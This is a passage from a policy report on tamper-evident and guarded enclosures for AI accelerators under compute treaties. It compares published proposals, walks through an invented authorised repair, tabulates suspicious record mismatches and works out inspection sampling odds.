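The sealed and guarded designs are more alike than their starting points suggest when used against a state that wants to avoid detection. Petrie and Aarne would first build a tamper-evident enclosure from existing technology, possibly including seals, locks and cameras. They estimate that adapting these methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, with deployment possible in one to three years. Like MIRI, they would add random inspections.

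Researchers differ on how much tamper-sensing hardware can contribute to security. Cankaya argues that nobody knows everything a state can do, so people have to watch the equipment. Petrie and Aarne reply that an enclosure doesn't have to be perfect, as long as getting around it costs most attackers more than they would gain. O'Gara and colleagues, however, consider it essential to protect robustly against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, and they list this among the problems that still need research.

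If a state expelled the inspectors and kept the building, the guards and cameras would reveal this at once, but the state would still have thousands of working accelerators. Both MIRI works assume an adversary who wants to stay hidden, so they focus on exposing violations and offer little against open seizure. Petrie and Aarne agree that exposing violations is enough for verification, because there is nothing left to verify once a state openly breaks a treaty.

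They think only a responsive enclosure would be enough to enforce limits on future use. The enclosure would face a much harder test in this role, because a state that had openly broken an agreement could assign thousands of experts to defeating it and work undisturbed for months. A method that worked on one accelerator might then work on all of them. The enclosure might only delay the state, and nobody has shown for how long.

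In the next few years, the guarded design looks more realistic because it can use existing machines. But it requires a state to let foreign guards and inspectors into its most sensitive data centres for years. If no state will accept that, a sealed enclosure that reports on its own becomes more attractive despite its technical problems.

### Proposals, prototypes and systems in use

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes a design between the two. Many chips can already prove to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, a process called attestation. Aarne would connect these proofs to verifiable access controls and to tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access. An AI company could then show customers or regulators that it was meeting its security requirements from moment to moment. According to Aarne,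 much of the technology exists, but a law or treaty can't require it until someone writes precise standards.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) deals with outside attackers who want to steal or manipulate a model, so its design does not have to guard against the owner. It proposes special buildings for running trained models, strictly divided into separate parts connected by data diodes, which let information through in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that critical components work as specified. Software would rarely change, and few people would have physical access. Limiting access would help any tamper sensor, because a server that staff seldom open causes fewer false alarms. RAND says that such centres can be built today with proven technologies, but urges detailed design and prototyping first.

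Cankaya also points to TamperSec, which works on enclosures for AI hardware, as a source of security research specific to AI. Cankaya doesn't say whether TamperSec has a prototype or a product in use.

| Design | Main adversary | Physical protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | An owner or state, covert or overt | Sealed enclosure with sensors | Proposal; a related prototype measures power use |
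| MIRI and Cankaya | A covert state | Guards, inspections, metal enclosures, sensors | Proposals, the barriers after a three-week study |
| Aarne | An owner who has to convince outsiders | Tamper-evident cameras and access records | Proposal that builds on attestation already in use |
| RAND | A foreign state stealing or altering models | Restricted access to a special building | Proposal |
| TamperSec | Not specified by Cankaya | Enclosures for AI hardware | Not established |

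Apple's servers, which have a factory-fitted tamper switch, are further along than any of these proposals because they already handle users' requests. The switch protects users from supply-chain tampering, but it was not designed to let a foreign inspector check on Apple.

All of these designs also miss accelerators that the owner never declared, because their sensors are only on known machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, which proposes a similar way to record network traffic, explicitly leaves that problem out.

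### An authorised repair, step by step

Petrie and Aarne call for access rules that keep anyone from using maintenance to disguise tampering, but don't give a procedure. The following repair is an invented example that combines parts of several designs. A network adapter has failed in tray 7 of a liquid-cooled rack, and a technician has to replace it.

At 13:30 the operator issues a work order. It lists the tray, the faulty part, the serial number of the replacement, two staff members and the hours of the work, 14:00 to 15:00. The operator sends the inspectors a digital fingerprint of the order before the work begins, so nobody can write or change the order afterwards. The system then issues a permit that suspends the automatic response to an opened lid for that tray only, but the sensors keep recording.

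Software moves the tray's work to other machines and erases the tray's keys. At 14:03 both people use their badges. At 14:05 a contact on the rack door opens, which switches the camera facing the rack from occasional still pictures to continuous video. The technician shuts down the tray, which is at 45 °C inside, and closes off the coolant.

At 14:08 the rack's position switch detects that tray 7 has left. The tray stops sending heartbeats, but its sensors keep running on a battery. The accelerometer records a tilt and a few knocks as the technician carries the tray to a bench in view of a second camera. The tray's temperature starts to fall towards the room's 25 °C. At 14:12 the lid switch opens, and the light sensor detects light in the same second.

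After the technician replaces the adapter, the second person photographs the inside of the tray, compares it with a reference picture and confirms that the old adapter is on the bench. The new adapter's serial number has to match the work order. At 14:27 the technician closes the lid, and the second person applies a numbered seal and photographs it.

The tray is back in the rack at 14:40 and starts at 14:45. The new adapter proves its identity by attestation, and the tray sends the log that its sensors recorded on battery power. The log should contain a single 15-minute opening. The inside of the tray should now be at about 28 °C if it cools with a time constant of 20 minutes, meaning that its excess over room temperature falls to 37% of its initial value in that time.

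Someone other than the technician compares these records and ends the permit. The tray receives new keys, resumes its heartbeats and returns to service only after the permit ends. The sensors store new reference readings, since the repair may have slightly changed the tray's vibration or resting angle.

### Records that don't match

An unauthorised opening would probably leave some of these records inconsistent with others. Most mismatches could also have a harmless cause, which someone has to rule out.

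| Mismatch | Possible tampering | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| The lid opens without a work order | An unauthorised opening | Urgent repair, loose lid or faulty switch |
| The order names tray 7, but tray 8 leaves the rack | Someone is using the order as cover | The technician pulled out the wrong tray |
| The light sensor responds, but the lid switch doesn't | A magnet is holding the switch, or someone has cut the wall | A failed lid switch |
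| The log shows two openings, but the video shows one | Someone opened the tray out of view | The lid was badly seated at first |
| The accelerometer records carrying while the video shows the tray on the bench | A replayed video or a substituted tray | Clocks that disagree, or a faulty sensor |
| The tray is cooler than its log allows | It was off for longer than the log shows | A cold draught |
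| The photograph shows an extra part | A hidden device | An outdated reference picture |

The temperature record gives a second, rough estimate of how long the tray was off. After ten minutes, the inside of the tray should still be at about 37 °C. If someone had edited the log to show only ten minutes, a reading of 28 °C would suggest that the tray had been off for about 40. An attacker could warm the tray before returning it, but would have to know about this check and get the temperature right.

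The hardest attack to detect is one that the authorised technician carries out during the repair. The work order, badge records, video and sensor logs would all match, because the opening was authorised. Only the component check could reveal a probe, and it fails if the second person is an accomplice or if the probe is inside a part that looks genuine. When the owner is the adversary, the owner also writes the work orders and chooses both people.

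Inspectors could therefore require the owner to keep every failed part for testing, to check whether it really failed, and could reopen some of the repaired trays. At the earlier upper estimate of 17 repairs a day for 10,000 trays, a site would have about 6,200 repairs a year. Suppose each repair was in a different tray and 20 of them concealed tampering. If inspectors reopened 300 repaired trays at random, they would have a 62% chance of picking at least one of the 20, compared with 45% if they chose the 300 from all 10,000 trays. If each examination found only half of the hidden devices, the chance of finding at least one among the 300 repaired trays would be 38%.
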